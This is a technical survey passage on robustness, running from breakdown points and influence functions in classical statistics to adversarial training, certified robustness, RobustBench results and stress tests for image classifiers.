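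No translation-equivariant estimator T of the centre can have a breakdown point above m/n, where n is the sample size and m is n/2, rounded up. Translation-equivariant means that adding a to every observation adds a to the estimate. To prove the bound, suppose that changing m observations of a sample X can never move the estimate by more than some finite B. Add a to m of the observations and call the result Y. Y differs from X in m places, so T(Y) lies within B of T(X). Y also differs from the fully shifted sample X + a in n − m places, which is no more than m. By equivariance, the bound B also holds for changes to X + a, so T(Y) lies within B of T(X + a), which equals T(X) + a. Therefore |a| ≤ 2B. But a can be arbitrarily large, so no finite B exists.

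Equivariance is essential here because an estimator that returns 170 cm whatever the data never breaks down. Davies and Gather, in *Breakdown and groups*, argue that comparing breakdown points seems useful only among equivariant methods. Marusic and colleagues met the same problem in Bayesian statistics, where a prior distribution expresses beliefs held before seeing the data. When they combined robust convex losses such as Huber's with priors whose tails are lighter than exponential, even replacing all the data could not break the result, a property they call undesirable.

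Breakdown points also explain failures that are hard to see from the influence function. Hampel reports that they explained why rules for deleting outliers sometimes performed unexpectedly poorly. A common rule deletes everything more than three standard deviations from the mean. With 1880 in place of 188 among the ten heights, the mean is 341.5 cm and the standard deviation 541 cm, so the false value is only 2.85 standard deviations from the mean and the rule keeps it. The same thing happens in samples of any size if a tenth of the observations sit at one distant value, because they raise the standard deviation enough to stay within the limit. Repeating the rule does not help.

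A breakdown point of 50% is much harder to reach in several dimensions. Hampel recalls that it seemed easy to reach until Ricardo Maronna essentially showed in 1976 that well-behaved equivariant estimators have a breakdown point of at most one divided by the dimension, or 5% in 20 dimensions. Statisticians then put much effort into equivariant estimators that still reach 50%, such as the least median of squares, which fits a line by minimising the median squared error. Hampel would rather have given up exact equivariance, since a gross error often affects a single coordinate and so breaks the equivariance anyway.

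### Four estimators at the normal distribution

The 10% trimmed mean drops the lowest and highest tenth of the observations and averages the rest. Huber's estimate here uses the cut-off 1.345, which makes it 95% as efficient as the mean on clean normal data. E[ψ′] is then the probability that a standard normal value lies between −1.345 and 1.345, which is 0.821. The estimate's gross-error sensitivity is therefore 1.345/0.821 = 1.64, and its local-shift sensitivity is 1/0.821 = 1.22.

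| | Gross-error sensitivity | Local-shift sensitivity | Breakdown point | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | infinite | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Median | 1.25 | infinite | 1/2 | 64% |
| Huber, cut-off 1.345 | 1.64 | 1.22 | 1/2 | 95% |
| 10% trimmed mean | 1.60 | 1.25 | 10% | 94% |

Judged by local-shift sensitivity, the mean is the best of the four and the median the worst. Gross-error sensitivity reverses that order.

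The last two rows are nearly the same apart from the breakdown point. At the normal distribution, the trimmed mean has exactly the same influence function as a Huber estimate with cut-off 1.28, the point that a tenth of the distribution exceeds. Even a deleted observation has influence, because when a false value at the top is deleted, a good value that would otherwise have gone stays in. Hampel lists this clarification of what trimming does among the first uses of the influence function, and calls it surprising.

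The trimmed mean and Huber's estimate respond very differently to two typing errors. Suppose the clerk enters 1830 for 183 and 1880 for 188. The trimmed mean drops only one of these values, so it rises from 172.1 to 378 cm. Huber's estimate, with the standard deviation taken as 10 cm, rises from 172.1 to 172.5 cm.

### Errors of ordinary size

The influence function gives the bias from a share ε of bad data as roughly εγ* in the worst case. It is possible to compute the true worst bias for each estimator by placing all the bad data far to one side. In standard deviations, the approximation and the true value are:

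| ε | Median | Huber, cut-off 1.345 | 10% trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.06, true 0.07 | 0.08, true 0.09 | 0.08, true 0.09 |
| 0.10 | 0.13, true 0.14 | 0.16, true 0.18 | 0.16, true 0.21 |
| 0.25 | 0.31, true 0.43 | 0.41, true 0.56 | 0.40, true infinite |
| 0.40 | 0.50, true 0.97 | 0.66, true 1.25 | 0.64, true infinite |

Hampel's rule of thumb is that the linear approximation is very accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still quite usable somewhat beyond half of it. For the median, half the breakdown point is ε = 0.25, where the approximation underestimates the worst bias by more than a quarter. That error may be acceptable for comparing estimators, but the approximation would be a poor guarantee. The trimmed mean shows why the approximation should be read together with the breakdown point. Its worst bias is 0.21 at ε = 0.10 and infinite just above that, a jump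 that cannot be seen from the influence function.

The breakdown point has the opposite defect, since only an infinite error counts as breakdown. If the four shortest people in the height records are replaced with four entries of 300 cm, the median rises from 172 to 185.5 cm. That is above the heights of nine of the ten real people, yet by definition the median has not broken down. In the table, the median and Huber's estimate both have biases of about one standard deviation at ε = 0.40, still well short of their breakdown points. Two estimators with the same breakdown point can also differ in accuracy at every smaller ε, as these two do.

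Lecué and Lerasle (2017), in *Robust machine learning by median-of-means*, changed the definition of breakdown to mean a loss of accuracy. Their breakdown number is the number of outliers a data set can contain before the estimator loses the accuracy it has on clean data. They studied estimators that split the data into blocks, average within each block and take medians across blocks. For a vector with d components and noise variance σ², the breakdown number is of the order of σ²d. It does not grow with the sample size n, so as a share of the observations it shrinks towards zero. This happens because a larger clean sample gives a more accurate estimate, which a smaller share of outliers is enough to spoil. Beyond the breakdown number, the error grows in proportion to the share of outliers, with no sudden collapse.

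### What breakdown can mean for a neural network

A neural network computes its output through layers of units. Each unit adds up its inputs with adjustable weights, adds an intercept and applies a fixed function to the result. Training changes the weights and intercepts in many small steps, each against the gradient, which lists the derivatives of the loss with respect to them. Werner (2022), in *Global quantitative robustness of regression feed-forward neural networks*, adapted the finite-sample breakdown point to networks that predict a number. Collect all weights and intercepts after training epoch k, a pass through the data, in a vector θ^(k). The breakdown point is then

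min { m/n : sup over X′ and k of ‖θ^(k)(X′)‖ = ∞ },

where X′ again differs from the original training data in m examples.

The supremum over k rules out early stopping. Without it, any network with limited step sizes would count as robust, because training could stop before the weights moved far. Werner points out that one could even stop right after choosing the starting weights and claim perfect robustness.

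Werner's first result concerns false values among the responses, the numbers the network should learn to predict. If the loss and the output have no upper limit and the gradient does not fade for large errors, one false response is enough to cause breakdown, so the breakdown point is 1/n. According to Werner, this remains true when the gradients are clipped, or capped in size. In the proof, a false response keeps adding a push of constant size, so the output weights eventually diverge.

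This claim is too general, because the other examples can counteract a single corrupted one. Werner allows networks with some weights frozen at zero. If all the weights are frozen at zero and only the output intercept is trained, using Huber's loss and all examples at every step, the network predicts the same number for every input. That number is Huber's estimate of the centre of the responses, which has a breakdown point of 1/2. A breakdown point of 1/n is more plausible for a network flexible enough to fit one example without changing its predictions for the rest, since nothing then limits the growth of the weights.

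Trimming makes the network more robust, and Werner obtains a breakdown point of (n − h + 1)/n when each training step averages only the h smallest of the n gradients. With 100 examples and h = 80, it takes 21 false responses to break the network. This result assumes that the false responses stay fixed during training. An attacker who controls half the responses and can change them after every epoch could keep each one slightly above the current prediction. The false examples would then have the smallest losses, the trimming would remove the good examples, and the weights would drift upwards without limit.

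False inputs are harder to analyse because many networks use units that output zero whenever their weighted sum is negative. A huge input with a negative weight in such a unit has no effect on the gradient, but the weight may turn positive later in training. Werner gives a condition on the starting weights under which a single false input causes breakdown, and leaves the general case open. He also ran simulations with up to 1,000 examples and 50 input variables, and concludes that they support using robust losses.

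A deeper problem with a definition based on the size of the weights is that different weights can describe the same network. In the units just mentioned, multiplying all incoming weights and the intercept by a million and dividing the outgoing weights by a million leaves every prediction unchanged. Infinite weights therefore need not mean bad predictions, and a network with moderate weights can still predict badly. For a network that predicts numbers, it would make more sense to ask whether the predictions on a fixed set of inputs can become arbitrarily large.

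That remedy fails for classifiers because their outputs are probabilities, which always lie between 0 and 1. Measuring the weights also fails. A classifier that already gets every training example right can usually reduce its loss further by scaling up its output weights. With the standard logistic loss and no penalty on large weights, endless training would drive the weights to infinity even on clean data, and Werner's definition would give a breakdown point of zero.

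Statisticians had already studied correlations, which are bounded. Hampel describes an unpublished 1978 thesis by Yves-Laurent Grize on the breakdown of three rank correlations, which use only the order of the observations. Kendall's and Spearman's correlations both had a breakdown point of 1 for some distributions, but 0.29 and 0.21 respectively in another setting. The results depended on the distribution of the clean data and on the distance used to measure contamination. Hampel was disappointed at first but came to think the work valuable.

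Lecué and Lerasle note that a share ε of outliers changes a classifier's error rate on the training data by at most 2ε, for all classifiers at once. Choosing the classifier with the fewest training mistakes would therefore be fairly safe when ε is small. But finding that classifier is computationally intractable in general, so practitioners minimise unbounded losses such as the logistic loss, which lack this guarantee.

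The limit of 1/2 on the breakdown point has a counterpart in two-class classification if harm means disagreement with the classifier trained on clean data. Flipping the labels of one half of the training examples gives the same data set as flipping those of the other half and then swapping every label. A training method that treats the two labels alike therefore produces opposite classifiers from the two corrupted data sets. At every input, exactly one of them disagrees with the classifier trained on clean data, so one of them must disagree with it on at least half of all inputs.

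## Worst-case risk under perturbed inputs, 1997 to 2026

Robust optimization is a branch of applied mathematics for finding the decision with the best worst case when every number in the data may be slightly wrong. Researchers in adversarial machine learning later adopted its mathematical form.

### Least squares with an opponent

In linear regression, a matrix X holds the feature values for each example, a vector y holds the responses, and the statistician picks weights w that make the residual y − Xw short. In 1997 Laurent El Ghaoui and Hervé Lebret studied robust least squares, in which the entries of X contain unknown errors of limited total size. They chose the w that minimizes the longest residual these errors could produce. If the errors affect only X and the root of their summed squares is at most c, that residual has length ‖y − Xw‖ + c‖w‖, so minimizing it penalizes large weights.

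Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, limited the errors feature by feature instead. An opponent may add to each column j of X any vector δ_j of length at most c. Their first theorem gives the worst case for a fixed w:

max ‖y − (X + Δ)w‖ = ‖y − Xw‖ + c Σ|w_j|,

where Δ has the columns δ_j. By the triangle inequality, the change to column j adds at most c|w_j| to the length of the residual, so the left side cannot exceed the right. The opponent reaches the bound by pointing every δ_j along the residual, with the opposite sign to w_j, so that all the additions line up.

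The right-hand side is a version of the lasso, a widely used regression method that penalises the sum of the absolute weights. (The usual lasso squares the length of the residual, but the two versions agree after the size of the penalty is adjusted.) The theorem helps explain why the lasso sets many weights to exactly zero. A feature helps only if its column has a component along the residual. If that component is no longer than c, the opponent can remove it, and the feature gets zero weight.

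The lasso is still not robust in Huber's sense. With squared residuals and a fixed penalty, one false response can move the weights arbitrarily far, so the breakdown point is 1/n. *The Trimmed Lasso* (2017) contrasts the "min-min" problems of classical robust statistics with the "min-max" problems of robust optimization. Least trimmed squares, a classical robust method, chooses both the weights and the examples to leave out so as to minimise the loss. Robust optimization chooses the weights that minimise the largest loss the errors can cause.

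### Adversarial risk and adversarial training

Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported adversarial examples for neural networks in 2013, and Goodfellow and colleagues later introduced a simpler way to find them. In *Robustness*, a lecture that also covers the lasso theorem and Huber contamination, Yu (2025) remarks that every classifier that gives more than one answer has adversarial examples, though it is surprising how common they are.

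As a formula, the adversarial risk at perturbation radius r is

R_r(θ) = E_P[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of ℓ(θ, (x + δ, y)) ].

Setting r = 0 gives the ordinary risk. Adversarial training minimises the same quantity on the training data:

min over θ of (1/n) Σ max over ‖δ_i‖ ≤ r of ℓ(θ, (x_i + δ_i, y_i)).

Aleksander Madry and colleagues made this min-max problem the standard approach for neural networks in 2017. The objective is still a sum of losses over the training points, so adversarial training is formally an M-estimator with an altered loss.

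For a neural network, nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly, so practitioners approximate it using the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Goodfellow's method takes a single step, moving each coordinate by r in the direction that increases the loss. Madry's method takes several smaller steps from a random start and, after each one, pulls the input back to within r of the original. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used ten such steps per image in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, and say that each training iteration therefore takes nine times as much computation as a regular one.

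Researchers also disagree about what counts as an error. The formula above compares the model's answer at x + δ with the label of the original x. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, compare it with the correct answer at x + δ, and note that many papers compare it only with the model's answer at x. All three definitions agree for an accurate model if no allowed change alters the correct answer. Otherwise they can differ a lot. Pydi and Jog (2022) point out in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* that even the best possible classifier can have positive adversarial risk under the formula above, because zero risk requires the two classes to lie at least 2r apart.

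### The linear case

For a linear classifier the inner maximum has an exact formula. Let the label y be +1 or −1 and let the classifier predict the sign of w·x + b. The prediction is right when the margin y(w·x + b) is positive. Suppose that the attacker may move each coordinate by at most r. A change δ adds y Σw_jδ_j to the margin, and the attacker makes every term of this sum as negative as possible by setting δ_j to r or −r, whichever has the opposite sign to yw_j. Each term is then −r|w_j|, so

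worst margin = y(w·x + b) − r Σ|w_j|.

Any loss that shrinks as the margin grows is largest at this point. If the perturbation is instead limited to Euclidean length r, the last term becomes r‖w‖.

The lasso also uses the sum of absolute weights, but as a separate penalty, whereas here the sum is part of each example's loss. With the logistic loss, an example with a huge margin adds almost nothing to the objective whether or not the attacker moves it, while the lasso penalizes the weights regardless of how well the examples fit.

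The formula also shows why many weak features are dangerous together. With d weights all equal to 1, the attacker shifts the score by rd, while independent unit-variance noise in each feature gives the score a standard deviation of only √d. The attacker's shift therefore grows faster than the noise as d grows.

### Two classes and a hundred features

Suppose there are two equally common classes and 100 independent features. Every feature has mean 0.2 in one class and −0.2 in the other, with variance 1 in both. Each feature alone predicts the class poorly, but their sum has mean 20 or −20 and a standard deviation of 10. The best classifier predicts the class from the sign of the sum and errs with probability Φ(−2), or 2.3%.

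An attacker who may move every feature by 0.1 shifts the sum by 10, which leaves an average margin of 10 and an error of Φ(−1), or 15.9%. At r = 0.2 the shift is 20 and the error is 50%. No other classifier could do better at this radius, because the attacker can make the two classes' distributions identical without knowing which classifier is used, by subtracting 0.2 from every feature of one class and adding 0.2 to every feature of the other.

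The classifier in this example already has the true means, so a better estimator could not help. The harm also depends on an opponent choosing the direction. If every feature moves up or down by 0.2 at random, the error rises only from 2.3% to 2.5%. Rossolini (2026), in *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, found a similar gap between random and adversarial changes on photographs.

Now leave the test inputs alone and corrupt the training data. Multiply each training example by its label, so that clean examples from both classes have mean 0.2 on every feature, and use the sample mean of these label-signed examples as the weights. Let 10% of them be false, with the value −v on every feature. In a large sample each weight approaches

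0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1v = 0.18 − 0.1v,

which is negative once v exceeds 1.8. All 100 weights then have the wrong sign, and the classifier is wrong on 97.7% of clean inputs. On one feature alone, −1.8 is only two standard deviations from the clean mean and would hardly look suspicious.

The median repairs this. As the earlier calculation for Huber contamination showed, a tenth of bad data can shift a median by at most 0.14 standard deviations, so every weight stays above 0.06. Errors in a large sample, with the false examples at −3, are:

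| Weights | Clean inputs | r = 0.1 | r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True means | 2.3% | 15.9% | 50% |
| Sample means, 10% false | 97.7% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Sample medians, 10% false | 2.3% | 15.9% | 50% |

The medians all fall by the same amount, so the weights stay equal and the classifier does not change. A cleverer opponent could make the weights unequal by pushing some features up and others down, but could not raise the error on clean inputs above about 8%. In this example, using the median removes nearly all the harm from contaminated training data but none of the harm from perturbed inputs.

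### A ball of distributions

Adversarial risk is defined by perturbing individual inputs, whereas Huber perturbed a whole distribution. The W∞ distance connects the two, because a model's adversarial risk equals its largest ordinary risk over all distributions within W∞ distance r of P, provided the labels stay fixed.

To see this, take any distribution P′ in that ball. Some coupling pairs each input from P with one from P′ at most r away. The loss at the input from P′ is at most the largest loss within r of the paired input from P, so the risk under P′ is at most the adversarial risk. Conversely, if the attacker replaces every input from P with the worst point within r, the altered inputs follow a distribution in the ball, and the ordinary risk under that distribution is the adversarial risk.

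The second half needs more care than this sketch gives it, because the attacker's choices must fit together into a proper probability distribution. Pydi and Jog show that the set of inputs from which an attacker can reach an error may not be a Borel set, the kind of set probability theory usually works with, even when the set of errors is one. They say that neglecting such issues has led to incorrect proofs. They then prove the equality under mild conditions on the loss, such as Lebesgue measurability in Euclidean space.

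Part of their proof reuses a tool from robust hypothesis testing. A hypothesis test decides which of two distributions produced the data. In 1973 Huber and Volker Strassen studied tests in which each distribution is known only to lie in some neighbourhood. They described a neighbourhood by the worst-case probability it allows for each set A:

v(A) = the largest value of P′(A) over all P′ in the neighbourhood.

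Such a set function is called a capacity. Unlike probabilities, the capacities of a set and its complement can add up to more than 1. For example, two of the ten heights in the clerk's records exceed 180 cm. An opponent who may move every height by up to 2 cm can raise 179 above 180, so "above 180" has capacity 0.3. The opponent cannot lower 183 to 180, so "at most 180" stays at 0.8, and the total is 1.1. If the opponent may instead replace any one height, the capacities are 0.3 and 0.9.

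Huber and Strassen's theory works for capacities that satisfy

v(A ∪ B) + v(A ∩ B) ≤ v(A) + v(B).

Neighbourhoods in total variation and in Prokhorov distance have this property, and Pydi and Jog prove that W∞ balls have it too. For a W∞ ball of radius r around P, v(A) is the probability under P of A^r, the set A enlarged by r, because A^r contains exactly the points that can be moved into A. Enlarging A ∪ B gives A^r ∪ B^r, and enlarging A ∩ B gives a subset of A^r ∩ B^r. Therefore v(A ∪ B) + v(A ∩ B) is at most P(A^r ∪ B^r) + P(A^r ∩ B^r), which equals P(A^r) + P(B^r) = v(A) + v(B).

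With this property, one can replace two neighbourhoods with a single hardest pair of distributions, one from each. Pydi and Jog prove that the lowest adversarial risk equals the lowest error any classifier can achieve in telling this pair apart. In the two-class example, the hardest pair is the two classes after each has moved a distance r towards the other on every feature. This pair corresponds to Huber's worst-case distribution F₀.

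For equally common classes, the lowest adversarial risk is ½(1 − D), where D is the smallest share of mass that must move more than 2r when one class is coupled to the other. At r = 0, D is the total variation distance between the classes. In the example, D is 0.954 at r = 0, 0.683 at r = 0.1 and 0 at r = 0.2, which reproduces the errors of 2.3%, 15.9% and 50%. In *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, Pydi and Jog (2019) derived the optimal couplings for several families of one-dimensional distributions, including the normal, and calculated lower bounds on adversarial risk for real data sets.

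The connection with testing also qualifies the usual contrast between the two fields. In a robust test, the statistician knows the two ideal distributions and must classify observations drawn from a distribution near one of them. The corruption is therefore in the data being classified, as in an evasion attack. Classical statisticians had studied this form of the test-time problem by 1973, but with neighbourhoods that also allow a few gross errors.

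### One argument for both kinds of attack

Mahloujifar and colleagues used concentration of measure to derive limits on robustness to both evasion and poisoning. Many high-dimensional spaces have this property, which means that any set holding half of the probability lies close to almost every point. If a classifier errs on even 1% of such a space, most inputs lie near an error. When inputs have n independent parts, an attacker can get a typical input misclassified by changing only on the order of √n of them.

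A training set of m independent examples is also a point in such a space, with one part for each example. By the same argument, an attacker who replaces roughly √m examples can make a bad outcome almost certain, even if all the replacements are correctly labeled. The share of the data replaced, about √m/m, goes to zero as the training set grows.

This result requires the bad outcome to have a probability of at least one over some polynomial in m when the data are clean, so it is less damaging to robust estimation than it looks. In the two-class example with many clean examples, the probability that training produces the wrong answer for a typical input shrinks exponentially in m, so the theorem does not guarantee the attacker any gain. It applies to inputs on which the outcome of training was already uncertain.

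### Attacks and certificates

The margin formula gives the exact worst-case error of a linear classifier, but researchers can usually only bound the worst-case error of a neural network. If an attack succeeds on 30% of the test images, the worst-case error on the test set is at least 30%, and it may be higher because a stronger attack may succeed on some of the remaining images. Attacks therefore give lower bounds on worst-case risk, or equivalently upper bounds on robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation within radius r.

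A certificate is a proof that no change within radius r alters the model's answer for a given image. A verifier is a program that searches for such proofs, and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines certified accuracy as the share of images for which the verifier succeeds. The verifier can fail on an image even when no change within the radius alters the answer, so certificates give upper bounds on worst-case risk. A model's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack.

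One family of certificates uses a bound on how fast the network's output can change. Suppose the gap between the score of the top class and that of any other class changes by at most L, a Lipschitz constant, for each unit the input moves. If the top class leads by m, it keeps its lead as long as the input moves less than m/L. For the linear classifier with a limit on each coordinate, L is Σ|w_j|, and the certificate is exact. For a network, multiplying bounds for the separate layers gives a valid L, but it can be far above the true value, which makes the certified radius too small. Engineers therefore build networks whose layers have small Lipschitz constants.

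RobustBench, a public leaderboard, includes one model for which the two bounds are nearly equal. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as "horse" and "truck", the model has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy under attack of 32.64%, but it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes Lipschitz-based methods as the unquestioned leaders in certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the same radius, and *LipNeXt* (2026) extends the approach to networks with a billion parameters.

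A model's measured accuracy under attack sometimes drops when a better attack is used. RobustBench tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and also records the lowest accuracy known from any attack. The accuracy of a defence based on differential equations fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when it was also tested on images that had fooled a related model. The accuracy of another defence, which keeps only the most active units in each layer, fell from 18.50% to 7.40%.

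### Results on CIFAR-10

RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 ranking uses r = 8/255, which allows an attacker to change every colour value in an image by up to 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The best listed models by year of publication, at their lowest known accuracy, are:

| Year | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
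| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2022 | 91.58% | 65.79% |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The 2018 model is Madry's, and the 2024 model is by Bartoldson and colleagues. In April 2026 the 2024 model still ranked first on a list that contained no models from 2025 or 2026. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of certified networks, also calls it the state of the art for performance under attack, but adds that nobody has certified its accuracy.

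Much of the recent progress came from more data and computation. Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 300 million artificial images, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They also fitted curves that predict robust accuracy from model size and the amount and quality of the data. The curves flatten out near 90%, and reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many. Extrapolating that far is fragile, but it makes a solution based only on more data and computation look implausible.

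In a small study by Bartoldson and colleagues, people also scored only around 90% on attacked images. The researchers attribute the remaining errors to images that the attack had changed so much that the original label no longer fitted. The standard formula counts "horse" as the right answer for such an image even if people no longer see a horse in it, whereas Mahloujifar and colleagues' definition does not. This evidence suggests that a perfect score at r = 8/255 would be the wrong goal.

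Robust models also do worse on unaltered images, and the two-class example can show why. If we add one strong feature with mean ±1 and variance 1, the best classifier for clean inputs uses all 101 features and misclassifies 1.3% of clean inputs, but its error is 36.0% under attack at r = 0.2. An attacker of that strength can remove the information in the 100 weak features, so the best classifier for r = 0.2 ignores them. Its error is 21.2% under attack and 15.9% on clean inputs. Both classifiers use the true means, so this loss of accuracy on clean inputs would remain even with unlimited data.

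In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared the accuracy of RobustBench models on unaltered images with that of ordinary models. The 98 CIFAR-10 models at r = 8/255 averaged 87.5%. The 96 that could be matched with an ordinary model of the same or a similar design trailed it by 7.6 percentage points on average. The ten most robust models trailed the best ordinary classifier, which scored 99.5%, by 5.9 points. These gaps combine the effect of robustness with the effects of differences in training methods and, for more than half of the matched models, in design. Bunzel names MeanSparse, a modification of the Bartoldson model, as the most robust, with 75.28% accuracy under attack. RobustBench lowers that figure to 73.10% after a stronger attack, which places MeanSparse below the Bartoldson model.

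*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher figure, 76.63% at the same radius, for a network of coupled oscillators trained without adversarial examples. The oscillators start in random states, so the same image can produce different outputs, and the attack has to average its gradients over 20 random draws. The leaderboard's deterministic models face a different test, and Habibi and colleagues treat the comparison as context only. The best earlier randomised defence they cite reached 71.29% under the same kind of attack. They also tried attacks that need no gradients, a sensible check because the network's randomness might hide useful gradients. Still, the lead over the Bartoldson model is 2.9 points, and stronger attacks have lowered several of the leaderboard's highest scores by 2 to 7 points.

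## Stress tests as a measure of robustness, 1972 to 2026

A stress test measures a method's performance under conditions chosen in advance, whereas an attack searches for the change to each input that does the most damage. Stress tests are attractive for complicated methods because they require no theory of the method being tested. Statisticians ran a large one decades before machine learning had leaderboards.

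### The Princeton study

Tukey, Huber, Hampel and three colleagues published their Princeton simulations in 1972 as *Robust Estimates of Location*. The design resembles a modern benchmark. A computer drew many artificial samples from a distribution with a known centre, and the main score of each estimator was the variance of its estimates. Huber recalls some 68 estimators in about 40 "situations", each a distribution paired with a sample size, while Hoaglin's *Monte Carlo Techniques in Studying Robust Estimators* (1973) counts 65 estimators and 30 situations in the first phase. Most samples had 20 observations, and the others had 5, 10 or 40.

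Tukey wanted compromise estimators that would do well on data ranging from normal to very heavy-tailed. Nearly all the distributions in the study had the form Z/V, where Z is standard normal and V is an independent positive number. If V is constant, the data are normal. If V is uniform between 0 and 1, small values of V produce enormous observations, and the resulting distribution, called the slash, has tails so heavy that it has no mean. Kafadar describes three "corners" that came out of the study: normal samples, slash samples, and samples in which exactly one observation comes from a normal distribution with ten times the standard deviation.

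The form Z/V also saved computing time. Once the values of V are known, each observation is normal, so the researchers could calculate part of the variance exactly and simulate only the rest. In results that Hoaglin reproduces, this was equivalent to drawing between 80 and 25,000 times as many samples when the data were normal, but only about 4 to 13 times as many for the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution. However, the form limited the study to symmetric distributions, so it could not detect the bias that asymmetric errors cause.

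The mean performed badly, and Hampel says the study included it only marginally, to show how bad it is. Huber's estimators, trimmed means and the Hodges–Lehmann estimator (the median of the averages of all pairs of observations) did quite well. But when distant outliers could occur, they were all needlessly less efficient than the kind of M-estimator Hampel preferred, whose ψ returns gradually to zero.

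The simulations also showed that one of the estimators tested, the "shorth", converges unusually slowly, which the theory had not predicted. The shorth is the mean of the half of the sample that covers the shortest interval. Huber remembers that the researchers first noticed the slow convergence in the computer output. The shorth's typical error shrinks like n^(−1/3) instead of the usual n^(−1/2), so halving the error takes eight times as many observations instead of four.

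Stigler (1977), in *Do Robust Estimators Work with Real Data?*, replaced the simulated samples with historical measurements. He ran eleven estimators on twenty data sets, which recorded the parallax of the sun in 1761, the density of the earth in 1798 and the speed of light around 1880, and compared the estimates with the modern values. Lightly trimmed means did somewhat better than the ordinary mean, but the ordinary mean compared favourably with many of the newer estimators. Part of the reason may be systematic error, which the Princeton simulations lacked because their distributions were all centred on the true value. A faulty instrument, such as a tape measure that reads slightly long, shifts all the measurements in the same direction, and no way of averaging them can correct that.

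### Altered photographs and new photographs

Tests of image classifiers followed a similar sequence, with artificial tests first and natural ones later. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich (2019) altered the test photographs from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They used 15 kinds of alteration, including noise, blur, snow, fog and heavy compression, at five strengths each. To score a network, they divided its errors on each kind of alteration by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012, and averaged the 15 ratios.

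ResNet-50, a network from 2015, misclassified 23.9% of the unaltered photographs, against 43.5% for AlexNet. On the altered photographs, the average ratio of its errors to AlexNet's was 76.7%. Hendrycks and Dietterich also compared only the errors that the alterations added. That average ratio was 105%, which shows no gain in robustness by this measure. On snowy photographs, for example, ResNet-50 did better only because it started from fewer errors, and the snow added about as many errors as it had for AlexNet.

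Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, asked whether success on synthetic tests carries over to shifts in real data, such as differences between photographs collected by different people at different times. They evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. To separate robustness from general accuracy, they compared each model's accuracy on the shifted photographs with the accuracy expected from its performance on the standard test set.

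Robustness to synthetic changes often carried over little or not at all to the natural shifts in the collection, and most techniques then in use gave no robustness to those shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, which helped in several cases but still left most of the drop in performance. For models that existed in 2020, a good score against noise or small adversarial changes was therefore poor evidence of how well a model would perform on photographs from a new source. These results do not rule out a synthetic test that could predict performance on natural data.

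Scores can also differ between copies of one model. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues (2020) trained 50 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in the random numbers used during training. The standard deviation of their accuracies was about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary ImageNet photographs. On heavily pixelated photographs, where accuracy averaged only 20%, it was about 2.4 points. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but differ elsewhere.

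The two-class example from the discussion of adversarial risk shows how this can happen. Suppose one classifier uses 100 weak features with means of ±0.2, and another uses a single feature with a mean of ±2, all with variance 1. Both misclassify 2.3% of clean inputs, so their clean error rates cannot distinguish them, however large the test set. If an attacker can move every feature by 0.2, the first classifier's error rises to 50% and the second's to 3.6%. A stress test on one trained network is therefore weak evidence about the training method unless someone repeats the training and tests the new networks too.

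### What a list of tests can establish

Write ℓ_j for the loss on an input under test j, equal to 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If the tests contain only changes that the threat model allows, then

max_j E[ℓ_j] ≤ E[max_j ℓ_j] ≤ worst-case risk.

The share of inputs that fail at least one stress test is larger than the error rate on the hardest test when different inputs fail different tests. Worst-case risk can be larger still, because an opponent can also use changes that are not on the list of tests. A list of tests can therefore prove that worst-case risk is high, but proving that it is low requires a certificate.

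The main CIFAR-10 ranking allows each colour value to change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, but snow and fog change many values by much more. Errors on snowy photographs therefore give no bound on worst-case risk within that limit, though they do under a threat model that includes snow.

An average over stress tests estimates the risk in a world where the tested conditions occur in the proportions used by the benchmark. Few benchmarks use proportions that can be justified as realistic. Hendrycks and Dietterich gave each of the 15 alterations equal weight, but a camera on a mountain road is exposed to more fog than one in a warehouse.

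Both points show up in the larger version of the two-class example, which adds one strong feature with a mean of ±1 to the 100 weak ones. One classifier makes the best use of all 101 features for clean inputs, and the other uses only the strong feature. Each change below moves every feature by 0.2:

| Change to the features | All 101 features | Strong feature only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 15.9% |
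| Each up or down at random | 1.4% | 16.3% |
| All up | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| Worst direction for each input | 36.0% | 21.2% |

The classifier with 101 features does far better under random changes but far worse under an attack. Shifting all features upward together is enough to make it the worse classifier, because the weak features then all push the score in the same direction. If deployment mixes random changes with this upward shift, the 101-feature classifier still has the lower average error unless the shift affects about 90% of inputs.

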